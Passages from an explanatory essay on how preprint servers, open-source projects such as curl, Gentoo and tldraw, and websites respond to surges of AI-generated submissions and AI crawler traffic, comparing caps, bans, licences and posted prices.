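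That is a rise of 4.4%, while a doubling over two years is about 3% a month. One month of data is too little to tell whether the cap failed, because submissions might have risen faster without it. The rise does show the limits of a quota per person, which limits prolific submitters but does not stop new people from submitting. Co-authors can also take turns to submit. The cap applies regardless of quality, so it blocks a researcher's excellent third paper but allows two weak ones from someone else.

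Open-source software projects, which often depend on a few volunteers, face a similar flood. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay people who found security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) writes that fewer than 5% of reports were real in 2025, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Curl stopped the payments at the end of January 2026. The payments had subsidized reports that burdened the maintainers, since a sender with an AI model could produce one in minutes and lost nothing if it was worthless. Ending them removes a motive for sending bad reports, but also one for sending good ones. Better AI models would not remove the burden, because somebody still has to fix each real flaw.

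Other projects restrict who may contribute or how. The Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, but it cannot reliably detect them and depends largely on contributors' honesty. In January 2026 tldraw, which makes drawing software, began automatically closing all code contributions from outsiders. That rule is easy to enforce because it applies regardless of how a contribution was made, so it also shuts out careful human programmers.

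### Who gets to bargain

The parties that negotiate individual deals are mostly large. Suppose a small site could earn $1,000 a year from 100,000 requests at a cent each, and a licence would take $5,000 of a lawyer's time. The site would lose money in any year it had to renegotiate. An AI company would hardly miss such a site, but would find Amazon's store or the New York Times harder to replace. A small owner can instead post a price, join a collective or block the crawler. Size may not fully explain why Amazon held talks with Meta but sued Perplexity, because Amazon had already lost in the appeals court when it blocked Muse, and suing had become less attractive.

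All these arrangements work best with companies that identify their traffic. A bot that poses as a person avoids the fee as easily as the ban, and the site still has to pay for trying to detect it.

None of this shows which regime is best, because nobody appears to have compared them under equal conditions. Publishers with licences had valuable archives and good lawyers to begin with, while sites that install puzzles are often already under heavy load. The 75% drop at Read the Docs comes from comparing one site before and after a block, and it doesn't measure what the lost downloads were worth to the people who wanted them.

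A network company that serves many websites could run a better test by randomly assigning similar sites, with their owners' consent, to free access, blocking or a posted price. It could then track server costs, income, human visits and disguised bots. The researchers would also need to watch sites outside the test, because a crawler that is blocked or charged may send its requests to sites that do neither.
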